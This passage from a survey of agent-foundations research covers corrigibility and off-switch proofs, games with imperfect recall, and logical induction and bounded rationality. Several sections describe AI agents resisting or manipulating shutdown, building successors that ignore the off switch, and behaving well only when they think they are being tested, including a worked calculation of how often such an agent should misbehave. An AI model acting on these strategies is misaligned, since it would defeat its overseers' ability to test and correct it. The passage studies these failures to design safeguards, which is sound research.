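*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents the matter as a debate over whether such disobedience is a feature or a bug. The case for a feature comes from a 2017 paper by Smitha Milli and three of the off-switch authors. As Carey explains it, they prove that a robot with correct beliefs about the human's goals does not harm the human on average by disobeying orders. The proof doesn't answer Carey, because the robots he describes have incorrect beliefs.

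Before Carey's paper, Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps while checking how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the model predicts badly, the robot defers permanently. Carey replies that a robot can pass this test and still be wrong. If it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, it will predict the human perfectly and then keep choosing the bad one.

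He thought the CIRL framework could probably describe a safe system. The system would need a small, verified module that overrides the robot on command, and the robot would need to have no incentive to remove that module, even when much of its other programming is wrong. This brings back most of the problem that Soares and colleagues posed in 2015, because they were asking about a badly designed robot and the off-switch game shows why a well-designed one would accept correction.

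### Reading incentives from a diagram

The causal incentives researchers started instead by asking what an agent has a reason to influence, given its objective and surroundings. In their causal influence diagrams, arrows between the agent's decision, its utility and other facts about the world show what directly affects what. An arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent can observe that fact before choosing.

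Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for a variable X:

- Value of information: the agent could do better if it observed X before deciding.
- Response incentive: every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in X.
- Value of control: the agent could do better if it could set X itself.
- Instrumental control incentive: the agent can affect its utility by using its decision to influence X.

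A response incentive can exist for a variable the agent does not observe. One of their examples is a university's model for predicting applicants' grades. If race affects which high school a student attends, and school quality affects grades, a model that is given only the school still responds to race.

The test for an instrumental control incentive on a variable X is a counterfactual in which X takes the value it would have under some decision *d*, while the decision's other effects on the utility stay the same. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some choice of *d* changes expected utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility, so the arrows alone are enough to check for the possibility.

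Their recommender system chooses posts to maximize clicks:

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

Another arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, and one runs from the user's original opinions to the later ones. The later opinions lie on a path from decision to utility, so the system may have a reason to change them, for example because emotional users are easier to predict. The original opinions have value of control, since they also affect clicks and the system would benefit from setting them. They have no instrumental control incentive because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

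Everitt and colleagues remove the incentive by changing the objective to the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The user's later opinions then have no causal path to the utility, so the system has no incentive to change them, though its posts may still do so as a side effect.

The method needs only the causal structure, which designers often know because they chose the objective. It can't show how strong an incentive is. A path in the diagram shows only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive.

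For an off switch, a designer would want the agent to have a response incentive on the button and no instrumental control incentive on it. These two conditions roughly capture the first three properties from 2015. They don't capture the fourth, because the analysis covers a single decision, and an agent with no reason to influence the button can still build a successor that ignores it.

### Control as a property of behaviour

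*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reintroduces successor agents. In its model, the agent makes two decisions, with a human request between them. For example, a future chatbot trained to keep people talking first decides whether to manipulate the user. The user may then ask it to stop, and it decides whether to obey. A separate variable records whether the system and all its subagents have shut down, so an agent that obeys the request but has already created subagents that won't stop counts as still running.

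They define a version of corrigibility called *shutdown instructability*, with three conditions:

- Obedience: a request to shut down always leads to shutdown.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation.
- Caution: shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0 for the human, so the agent can't make itself indispensable.

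An agent that meets all three conditions has non-negative expected utility for the human. Whenever shutdown is better, a vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent complies, so the outcome is at least as good as always shutting down. Caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

Soares and colleagues wanted to remove the agent's incentive to resist. Carey and Everitt restrict only its behaviour, which makes the property easier to test. Their definition also allows some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result is good enough that a vigilant human wouldn't stop it. If shutdown is harmless, an agent that always shuts down at once also satisfies the definition, so the definition doesn't require the third and fifth properties.

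Carey and Everitt then compare ways of building such an agent. Utility indifference works only if the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier, an assumption that rules out the heavy-machinery case.

Causal indifference, a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor, does better. The agent plans for a world where the button is pressed and one where it isn't, and ignores any effect its actions have on which world it is in. In the coin example, the agent ignores the arm's effect on the chance of heads, so it gains nothing by building the arm. Because the agent also cares about the world where the button is pressed, it has a reason to make sure its machinery responds to the button. But it has no reason to keep the human informed, so the human may not know when to press the button.

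Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximizes the agent's task utility subject to the three conditions. It is guaranteed to work if any policy satisfies them, but two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, are defined using the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had this function could just build an agent to maximize it.

### A proof with all five properties

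In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon claims to meet the whole 2015 list without that function. Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer.

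In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it expects the human to know better. Nayebi's agent defers because waiting for approval scores +1 on its top goal and any other move scores −1, so its deference doesn't depend on the human being rational. This design also avoids a problem that Garber and colleagues found in 2025 in a version of the game where the human and robot each see only part of the situation. According to Nayebi, giving the human more information in that version can make the robot less willing to wait.

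This is close to the penalty approach that Soares and colleagues compared to a refrigerating toaster. Nayebi responds by putting the safety goals above the task and bounding the effect of errors in learning them. In the one-round game, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the error. But the error has to be small for every possible history, and ordinary training keeps it small only on average over the data.

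The multi-round version has a more serious limitation. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the most the agent can score in one round and γ is the weight it gives the next round relative to the current one. One margin is always smaller than the weight on the fourth goal, and M is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent gives little weight to future rounds, but the usual reason to resist shutdown is what the agent could achieve later.

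### Which requirements survived

Corrigibility meets the test for adoption because several university groups published peer-reviewed papers on it over eight years. The versions they studied differ a good deal in which parts of the original problem they kept.

| 2015 requirement | Off-switch game | Incentive diagrams | Shutdown instructability | Nayebi's ranked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down on request | Kept by the rules once the robot defers | Kept as a response incentive | Kept | Kept |
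| 2. Don't prevent the request | Kept if the human errs rarely and the robot's beliefs are right | Kept as the absence of a control incentive | Kept where shutdown is the better outcome | Kept |
| 3. Don't cause the request | Kept if the human is rational | Kept as the absence of a control incentive | Dropped | Kept |
| 4. Successors obey too | Dropped | Dropped | Kept as an outcome | Assumed with many rounds, absent with one |
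| 5. Otherwise maximize U_N | Replaced by the human's own utility | Left to the designer | Dropped from the definition | Kept, with lowest priority |

The requirement about successors received the least attention. It doesn't apply to the robot in the off-switch game, which can't build anything. Elliott Thornley, an Oxford philosopher who wants decision theorists to work on the problem, also leaves it out of his three-part statement of the problem: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

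Part of the reason may be that the requirement was never quite clear. Soares and colleagues saw a tension between it and the fifth requirement, since an agent that maximizes U_N until the button is pressed won't use any resources to keep its successors obedient. They couldn't say how much it should use. Demanding obedience above all else would be no better, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

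Nayebi avoids the question by stipulating that every new agent inherits the same five goals. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program, one can construct an agent that misbehaves if and only if the program halts, so such a procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible. But the agent on the building site was writing new control software, and it can't use a rule about exact inheritance to judge software that differs from its own. MIRI studied this difficulty as the problem of tiling agents.

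## Imperfect recall in agents that forget or are copied

The study of players with imperfect recall, who may forget what they knew or did earlier in a game, began in game theory, not at MIRI as corrigibility did. AI researchers took it up later through work on poker programs, and some now use it to model systems that can't tell whether they are being tested or deployed.

Game theorists draw a game as a tree of decision points and group the points that a player can't tell apart into *information sets*. The player has to follow the same rule at every point in a set, though that rule can include tossing a coin. A player has perfect recall if any two points in the same set come after the same sequence of its own information sets and choices, and imperfect recall otherwise. The extreme case is *absentmindedness*, where two points on a single path belong to the same set, so the player can't tell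 whether it has been there before.

### From Kuhn to poker

Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, but game theorists then did little work on games with imperfect recall. One exception was John Isbell, who in 1957 treated the forgetful player as an organization whose members want the same thing but can't tell each other everything. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein revived the subject in 1997 with *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, which doesn't discuss AI.

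Poker programmers had a practical reason to use imperfect recall. The full game tree of Texas hold'em is too large to solve, so a program solves a smaller abstraction of it. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) explain that a program with perfect recall has to maintain every distinction it has drawn, even those that no longer matter. A program that forgets unimportant parts of the past can represent the present in more detail. *Imperfect-Recall Games* calls such abstractions a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit hold'em, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in 2018 and 2019.

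### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he has to take the second exit off the highway, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he takes neither, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

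If he can't randomize, his best rule is always to continue, because a rule of always exiting takes him off at the first exit. He does better by randomizing at each intersection. If he continues with probability *p*, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is:

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

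The puzzle begins when he reaches an intersection and reconsiders. On this plan he always comes to the first intersection and comes to the second on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of the intersections he sees are first ones. Suppose he takes 3/5 as his credence that he is at the first, and asks what probability *q* of continuing he would now like to adopt, both here and at any later intersection. His expected payoff is:

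(3/5)(4*q* − 3*q*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*q*)

The best *q* is 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. He wants to change the plan even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect when he was in the bar. If he switches at the first intersection, his true average drops from 4/3 to 1. The only rule he would never want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which averages about 1.19.

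The conflict disappears if he decides only what to do at the present intersection and assumes that he will follow the plan at any other. Exiting is then worth:

(3/5)(0) + (2/5)(4) = 1.6

If he continues from the first intersection, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and go on to the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. Continuing from the second is worth 1. Continuing is therefore worth:

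(3/5)(2) + (2/5)(1) = 1.6

He is indifferent between the two actions, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes this test in any decision problem with imperfect recall.

The argument depends on the credence of 3/5, but the driver could instead calculate his credence by dividing the probability of each complete trip equally among the intersections on that trip. A third of his trips end at the first exit and the rest pass through both intersections, so his credence that he is at the first would be 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Exiting would then be worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would want to depart from the plan after all. Philosophers have the same disagreement about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of the earlier waking.

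Piccione and Rubinstein found that a driver who divides the probability can lose money. Suppose chance sends him, with equal probability, down a road with one intersection or a road with two. If he divides the long road's probability between its two intersections, his credence that he is on the short road is 1/2, so at every intersection he accepts a bet that wins $1.10 if he is on the short road and loses $1 if he isn't. He makes the bet twice on the long road, so he wins $1.10 or loses $2 with equal probability, an average loss of 45 cents. Piccione and Rubinstein still didn't claim to know which credence is right.

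Other game theorists disputed whether there was a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver's considerations differ between the bar and the road but find no inconsistency. They insist that a driver at one intersection can determine only what he does there. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that the inconsistency is only apparent. Itzhak Gilboa models the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to act first. That game has an equilibrium in which one agent exits and the other continues, with a value of 2, which no single forgetful driver can achieve.

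Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that each solution works by adding an assumption, and that they were still confused about how to resolve the paradox. They also described a variant in which a program chooses the driver's action and then offers to erase itself and install a fixed probability of continuing. Even if the program computes the best plan, a driver who maximizes expected payoff at the intersection will accept some of these offers. MIRI researchers later asked a similar question about agents that can replace their own designs.

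### Why forgetting matters for AI

People forget unpredictably, which makes their forgetting hard to model, but designers can choose what an AI system forgets. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors. People may not want to reveal their HIV status or medical history unless the system deletes what it learns about everyone it turns down. Vincent Conitzer's 2019 example is a driving assistant that must judge a driver's skill but isn't allowed to store information about that person.

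Copying an agent creates the same structure as forgetting, even though no memories are deleted. If one system runs in many places and the copies don't share memories, each copy acts without knowing what another has just seen or done. All the copies follow the same policy, so the designer, like the absent-minded driver, has to choose one rule for several indistinguishable situations.

Testing is the application of imperfect recall closest to AI safety. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests, so its cars could pass them and still pollute more on the road. An AI agent that recognizes a simulation could likewise behave well only while it is being tested. If it can't tell a simulation from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests, it faces the absent-minded driver problem.

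In a simple example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if it misbehaves after deployment, 1 if it behaves after deployment, and 0 if it misbehaves in a test, because then nobody deploys it. Suppose it always faces *n* tests first and behaves with probability *g* on each occasion. Its expected payoff is:

*g*ⁿ(10 − 9*g*)

With one test, the agent does best by behaving 56 per cent of the time, and with two tests, by behaving 74 per cent of the time. With nine or more tests, its best policy is always to behave, even though it would prefer to misbehave if it knew the tests were over.

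### How hard the games are to solve

*Imperfect-Recall Games* compares three solution concepts by how much computation they require. Nash equilibrium considers changes to a player's whole strategy, so with only one player it is an optimal strategy. The other two follow evidential and causal decision theory and consider changes at one information set at a time. In an evidential equilibrium, a player considering a different action assumes it would take that action every time it is in the same information set, while in a causal equilibrium it assumes it would do so only once.

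Suppose the highway has three identical intersections, and the driver gets 6 for taking the third exit and 0 otherwise. Always exiting gets him 0. It is a causal equilibrium because continuing once would only take him to the second exit, where he would still get 0. It isn't an evidential equilibrium, because continuing with probability 2/3 at every intersection would get him 8/9 on average. Every Nash equilibrium is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither converse always holds.

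With several players, a game of imperfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium. The paper's example is a penalty kick in which the shooter chooses left or right before the whistle, forgets the choice, and chooses again just before kicking. The shot succeeds only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper guesses wrong. If either player favours one side, the other can exploit it. If both randomize evenly, the shooter fails to match her earlier choice half the time, so she would gain by always choosing the same side.

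The table gives the main complexity results. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

| Problem | Complexity | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| One player: is a given payoff achievable? | ∃ℝ-complete | Deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers |
| The same, allowing a small error | NP-complete | Yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution |
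| One player: find an approximate evidential equilibrium | PLS-complete if the number of actions is fixed | Searches that must succeed because step-by-step improvement eventually stops |
| One player: find an approximate causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | Similar searches over continuous quantities; the overlap of PLS and PPAD |
| Several players: does a Nash equilibrium exist? Does an evidential one? | ∃ℝ-hard and in ∃∀ℝ | ∃∀ℝ: deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a polynomial condition whatever values other numbers take |
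| The same, allowing a small error | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Problems in reach of an NP search that can also consult an instant solver for NP problems |
| Several players: find an approximate causal equilibrium | PPAD-complete | Searches that must succeed because of a fixed-point argument, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game |

The first, second and fourth results come from earlier papers, the oldest by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo in 1992. The other four were new in 2024. The hardness results hold even when the game has no chance events, because a player's uncertainty about its own forgotten moves can take their place.

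If the usual assumptions about these classes are right, causal equilibria are easier to find than the other two. Tewolde and his co-authors ask whether causal reasoning might therefore suit agents with limited computing power. But the table compares only how hard the equilibria are to find, and a causal equilibrium can be worthless, as in the case of the driver who always exits.

### What memory is worth

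*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a player would gain by remembering everything it once knew. The value of recall is the player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver would get 4 instead of 4/3, so his value of recall is 3.

In single-player games with optimal play, memory can help only if the game has absentmindedness or chance events. Berker and colleagues bound each effect separately, then combine the bounds. The bound for absentmindedness depends on how likely a forgetful player is to reach the best outcome by choosing actions at random, in the proportions that outcome requires. The driver's best outcome requires one "continue" and one "exit", so he tosses a fair coin at each intersection and reaches it with probability 1/4. This gives a bound of 4 on the value of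 recall.

The bound can be exact, and the loss can then be very large. In one of their examples, a player must choose left for the first half of a game and right for the second half, but forgets everything after each move. A player with memory would always win, but this one can do no better than toss a coin at each move, which wins a ten-move game with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Calculating the value of recall is NP-hard even with one player.

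With several players, better memory can make everyone worse off. In one example, Alice can try out an investment bot before trusting it with her money. A bot that can't remember whether the trial is over has a reason to cooperate throughout, because an attempt to steal would probably be caught during the trial. Alice therefore trusts it, and both gain. A bot with perfect recall will cooperate in the trial and steal afterwards, so Alice, anticipating this, doesn't invest. Like readable source code in program equilibrium, forgetting gives the other player a reason to trust.

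### Solving them in practice

Gimbert and colleagues looked for games with imperfect recall that are still easy to solve. In a game with *A-loss recall*, players remember where they acted and lose information only by forgetting which actions they took. Algorithms can solve one-player games of this kind in polynomial time.

Some other games become A-loss games if the moves are reordered. Suppose two teammates each choose a side of a coin after a die roll. They win if the sides match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. The first teammate knows roughly what the roll was, and the second knows nothing about it. Viewed as one player, the team forgets what it learned about the die. But the second teammate sees nothing before choosing, so they could choose first instead. The team then forgets only its own earlier choice, which A-loss recall allows.

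Gimbert and colleagues prove that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent A-loss version, and they give an algorithm that finds the smallest one. That version may be exponentially larger than the original, as one would expect for an NP-hard problem. Because the result excludes absentmindedness, it doesn't apply to the absentminded driver or to the agent that can't tell how many tests it has already taken.

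Tewolde and colleagues included such agents in the first set of benchmarks for decision problems with imperfect recall. Their 61 test problems come from three families:

- Simulation problems extend the testing example to several scenarios, such as city and highway driving for an autonomous car, and to several rounds after deployment.
- Detection problems ask the agent to find groups of suitable candidates in a network, while it forgets every unsuitable candidate it has checked. They resemble a game of Battleship in which the player forgets its misses.
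- Random problems have randomly generated trees and payoffs, and guard against a selection that happens to favour one algorithm.

The game trees run to more than 20 million nodes, including chance events and final outcomes as well as decisions. Tewolde and colleagues compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best solution if it finishes, with faster methods that search for causal equilibria. Some were versions of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the strategy in the direction that improves it most. Others were versions of *regret matching*, a family of game theory algorithms that poker programs later used very successfully. These keep a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and play the actions in proportion to their positive totals.

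| Method | Tuning | Converged | Matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | None reported | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | Best of 4 step sizes | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive form of gradient descent | Best of 27 settings | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | None needed | 84% | 70% |
| Regret matching+, which resets negative totals to zero | None needed | 90% | 70% |

Gurobi failed on all but small problems. On a simulation problem with about 4 million nodes, regret matching+ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. The case for regret matching over AMSGrad is less clear because AMSGrad converged more often, though Tewolde and colleagues had to try 27 settings for it. In the results they print in detail, whenever Gurobi finished and so established the optimum, the fast methods found it too, but they aren't guaranteed to. On one random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi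 found a strategy worth 0.69 before it ran out of time, while none of the fast methods got above 0.65.

### Old problem, new application

Imperfect recall doesn't count as an adopted agent foundations problem, because game theorists defined it, argued over it and proved its basic hardness result before MIRI existed. Agent foundations researchers borrowed from game theory instead. Wei Dai took the absent-minded driver problem from Aumann and colleagues for a post on the forum LessWrong, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, and offered updateless decision theory as the solution. Under that theory, the driver works out the best plan and follows it at every intersection, without asking how likely he is to be at the first. Dai wondered why professional decision theorists hadn't proposed this, and one of his guesses was that the idea was too obvious to publish.

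Safety research contributed an application. The testing problems in the 2026 benchmarks come from work on simulating AI agents, and FOCAL's researchers cite such tests as a reason to study these games. Gimbert and colleagues, who work in Bordeaux, Liverpool and Chennai, give other reasons, namely poker, teams and privacy. The main finding of the benchmarks paper concerns optimization in general.

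The mathematical work has nevertheless come close to Dai's position. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that an AI agent should judge each choice by its effect on the expected payoff from the start of the game, regardless of where in the game the agent believes it is. The paper presents this as a modelling choice and defends it in only a few paragraphs. Its complexity results also raise a problem for updateless decision theory. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even for a single player, so an agent with limited computing power needs some other account of what it should do.

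## Bounded rationality and reasoning under limited computation

Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice, assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows logically from its information, so it doesn't help an agent that lacks the computing power to find the best plan. MIRI's agenda treats this gap as the problem of logical uncertainty, but academics had noticed it much earlier. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about it in 1950, and Leonard Savage used remote digits of π as his example in 1967.

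### Why probability theory has no room for a guess about π

Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a probability of 10 per cent to the claim that it is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why the laws of probability don't allow this. If the claim is true, arithmetic proves it, so it follows from 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the claim must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning gives it a probability of 0. The probability must therefore be 1 or 0, and nobody can tell which without computing the digit.

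The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability has the same flaw. Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone who breaks them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But suppose the digit is a 7 and the reasoner sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit is certain to gain 90 cents. To be safe from every such bookmaker, a reasoner has to know all of mathematics. Philosophers, including Ian Hacking in 1967, had called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues, who were all at MIRI, proposed one that limits the bookmaker's computing power.

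### Logical induction as a market

In logical induction, a reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a *deductive process* publishes more and more theorems. The traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, and their running time on day *n* must be polynomial in *n*.

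Many sentences have not yet been proved or disproved, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that simple propositional logic can't rule out from the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all these assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

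Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof appears, the trader can lose only what it has spent. After that, it gains 50 cents a day without limit, so this market is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit without knowing what a sentence means. If a sentence and its negation together cost 80 cents, buying both guarantees a profit of 20 cents.

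Sentences about the market itself could leave it without a stable price. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. At any lower price it is worth $1 and traders should buy, while at 50 cents or more it is worth nothing and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would want to trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

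"Logical Induction" constructs a logical inductor with an algorithm that goes through a list of all efficient traders, adding one more each day. The algorithm gives the traders limited budgets and merges their orders into those of a single large trader, then looks for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, but the prices prevent that.

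### Two consequences

Many properties of good reasoning follow from the single criterion. For example, a logical inductor learns to recognize theorems before anyone proves them. If an efficient program can write out an endless list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, however long its proof is. Otherwise a trader could wait for the price of some theorem on the list to fall below, say, 95 cents, buy a share, hold it until the proof appears and then start again. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than $1.

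Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all its inputs. Running the program on the *n*th input proves the claim that its output there is 0, 1 or 2, but this may take far more than *n* days. The market nevertheless learns to price the *n*th claim near $1 by day *n*.

A logical inductor also learns to use frequencies when it can do no better. If no efficient trader can pick out in advance a group of digits of π in which 7s are unusually common or rare, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. This applies only to digits very far out, because an efficient program can compute the *n*th digit in the time it has on day *n*, and the market learns the right answers for those digits. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no efficient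 trader is known to be able to compute the digits in time.

### What the guarantee costs

MIRI announced the logical induction algorithm as computable but inefficient, and "Logical Induction" calls its running time "abysmal". Each day the algorithm has to simulate more traders, most of which contribute nothing useful. The paper gives no figure for the running time because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders.

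Another difficulty, besides speed, is that all the results above describe what happens eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give the length of the wait. Suppose a formula gave, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a deadline after which the sentence's price must stay above the threshold if the sentence is a theorem. One could then search for a proof of the sentence while checking whether its price is ever at or below a threshold after that threshold's deadline. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the check eventually finds a threshold that the price has failed to stay above. This procedure would decide whether any sentence is provable, which is known to be impossible.

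The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so a market could set absurd prices for its first million days and still qualify. One therefore can't use the theory to determine what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture today.

Garrabrant and colleagues never meant logical inductors for practical use. They compare them to Solomonoff's theory of induction, which is uncomputable but whose basic method of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. The comparison is a fair defence of an idealized model, but it leaves the question of limited computing power largely open. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical induction sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner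 can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task requires.

A logical inductor also doesn't make decisions. Nobody can direct it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, because it has no way of selecting which problems to work on. As Garrabrant explained in 2017, giving its probabilities to an agent that maximizes expected reward fails because the agent would need sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took actions that it doesn't take.

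### An agent that learns which promises to trust

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not require such beliefs. Its agent faces an endless sequence of decisions. In each round it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then observes the actual reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The theory does not specify what reward the other options would have given.

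The agent has access to a set of *hypotheses*, such as all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- It has grounds for rejecting hypotheses. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in these tests minus the total it promised, must fall without limit.

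Suppose that in every round the agent can take a sure 0.6 or make a bet that pays 1 or 0 depending on a binary digit of π. The digits come from positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent can't predict them better than chance. Three hypotheses illustrate the conditions.

| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward in tests | Change in record per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure option | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
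| Bet on the digit | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.49 | 0.5 | +0.01 |

Following the hypothesis that recommends the sure option always yields the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record never falls. The agent may therefore reject it only finitely often, which means its estimate must eventually stay at 0.6 or above. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also reach 0.6, which requires taking the sure option in nearly every round. The agent must keep testing the hypothesis that promises 0.9, but the tests can become so rare that they don't lower its long-run average reward.

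The hypothesis that promises 0.49 makes no difference here because the agent's estimate is already higher. If the sure option gave a reward of only 0.4, this hypothesis's record would rise with testing, and the agent would have to raise its estimate to 0.49. The same argument applies to hypotheses that promise 0.499 and so on, so the estimate would approach 0.5 and the agent would learn to bet.

The same conditions also handle a problem that a logically omniscient agent cannot. One option gives a certain reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew it would choose the sure option, it would know the other was worth 1 and switch. If it knew it would choose the other option, it would know that option was worth 0 and switch back, so such an agent can't exist. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns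 to take the sure 1/2, because that option always gives the reward predicted by the hypothesis recommending it, while the other gives 0 every time the agent tries it.

Computer scientists already study repeated choices with advice from competing experts as *multi-armed bandit* problems. They usually judge an agent by its regret, the gap between the reward it got and the reward it could have had. In the problem above, a deterministic agent has a regret of 1/2 in every round, whichever option it takes. It could reduce its regret by randomizing if the environment couldn't predict the outcome, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require randomizing. They also note that minimizing regret can even mean minimizing the reward the agent actually gets.

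Building such agents takes much less computation than building logical inductors. Oesterheld and colleagues' design runs an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses its wealth, but it also receives a small allowance, so it can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

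The auction has to take longer to run than the hypotheses, but only slightly. If it were as fast, some hypothesis could simulate the agent and always predict a reward of 1 for an option the agent was about to pass over. The agent would never test that hypothesis and so would have no grounds for rejecting it. As with logical induction, the agent is sure to behave well only in the long run.

### When two such agents meet

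Each player in a game is part of the other's environment, so games raise the same difficulty as the option that depends on the agent's choice. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two of their agents playing a repeated game. Each agent's long-run average payoff is at least the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed action. Conversely, for any mix of outcomes that gives both players more than this, some pair of these agents comes arbitrarily close to it.

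In the prisoner's dilemma with Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs, defecting guarantees 1 and mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, so two agents can learn to cooperate in almost every round. This is surprising because each agent cares only about its reward in the current round. Ordinary folk theorems for repeated games rely on the threat of later punishment, which has no effect on such an agent.

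Cooperation can last because of how the agents test hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises a payoff of 3.5. If the other agent also defects in the rounds when the first agent tests this hypothesis, each test yields a payoff of only 1 and the hypothesis's record falls. The first agent may then go on cooperating, even though it would have gotten 4 by defecting in any other round. The theorem shows that suitable pairs of agents exist, but other pairs will end up defecting almost all the time. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict what two independently designed agents would do.

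The theory also bears on the older dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Boundedly rational inductive agents learn to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, and they generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends in problems of this kind. Program equilibrium let academics avoid the dispute, but here the evidential answer follows from a rule about learning from rewards, so a causal decision theorist would have to object to that rule.

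### The older tradition

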